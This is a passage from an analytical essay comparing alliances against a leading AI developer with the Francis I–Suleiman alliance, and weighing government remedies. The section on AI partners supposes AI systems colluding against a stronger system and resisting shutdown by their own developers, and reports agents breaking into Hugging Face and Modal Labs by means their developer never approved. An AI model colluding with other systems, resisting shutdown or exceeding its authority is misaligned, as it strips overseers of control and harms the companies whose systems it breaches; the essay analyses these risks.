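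A coalition that kept a second or third developer in business might also benefit outsiders. Corrigan argues that competition encourages new ideas and keeps an industry from depending on a few nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. The coalition would help less if the partners merged everything and became the new leader, a danger Kaufman and colleagues also mention when discussing states that help bring down an old hegemon.

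### When the partners are AI systems

Several weaker AI systems might themselves ally against a stronger one, with or without their developers' approval. They might coordinate much better than Francis and Suleiman did, because they could exchange plans in seconds, and copies of the same model might pursue the same goals, which would give them less reason to desert each other.

An alliance of AI systems against a leading developer would be a reason for alarm. Developers need to be able to stop their systems, and a group of systems that could resist a leading developer could probably resist its own developers too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, as Axios reported, a second company, Modal Labs, they were pursuing a goal their developer had set by means it never approved. Those agents were not forming an alliance, but a coalition of such agents might do the same on a larger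 scale.

A developer could also treat its own AI systems as the ally that helps it catch up. This has already happened to some extent. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code. A developer falling behind has a strong incentive to give its systems more work and check less of it. Because these systems are already inside the company's computers, the Byzantine comparison again fits better than the French one.

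The sixteenth-century record offers little help beyond this. Francis and Suleiman were slow, mortal and independent of each other, which caused much of what went wrong between them. Whether people can inspect what an AI system does and switch it off also matters more than whether it truly fears or dislikes anything.

### Does a lead last?

Optimists can reply that a decisive lead in AI is unlikely. Leads so far have been short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that the United States did not gain a lasting lead in capability over China, even though it had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that followers can learn from a leader's models or steal them, and that a threatened government might sabotage a leader or even attack it.

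Critics can reply that a lead in capability is only part of a leader's power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which computing power produces better models, better models attract customers, and revenue from those customers pays for more computing power. Corrigan likewise expects the market to become less competitive if governments do nothing. A follower may copy a model within months but still lack the data centres and customers it needs to stay in business.

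Both replies are persuasive, partly because they concern different measures, but neither helps the case for an alliance much. If leads disappear quickly, the followers can catch up separately and don't need a partner they despise. They need a partner more if leads reinforce themselves, but they also have less time and more to lose from a failed attempt. An alliance makes most sense in between, when a lead is large enough to frighten the followers but grows slowly enough for them to respond, as was the case with Charles's lead over Francis.

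### Governments as an alternative

Governments can restrain a leading AI developer without relying on a coalition of its rivals. Francis had no higher authority of this kind to turn to, since the pope could arrange a truce between him and Charles but could not make either keep it.

Corrigan cites AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. In 1956 an antitrust settlement required it to license more than 7,800 patents without charge, and follow-on inventions outside telecommunications rose by about 15 per cent. Smaller companies gained access to the leader's technology without having to trust each other. The same remedy would be dangerous for AI models that could help people build weapons, but a government could require access to computing power or distribution instead.

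States that fear another state's lead could use a different arrangement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses controls built into AI chips that would let each bloc of states switch off much of the others' computing power. The blocs would not expect to use this veto often, but the threat of it would help lagging states persuade the leaders to slow down or share technology. Francis wanted similar leverage from Suleiman's fleet, which had to make a fifty-day voyage to provide it. The chip arrangement would require tamper-proof chips, and it would give a reckless state a veto as well.

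Governments could also combine the developers themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that could eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. The partnership would have a clear lead over every rival, which might reduce the pressure to cut corners. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power, so countries outside the partnership would have reason to fear it as the new leader.
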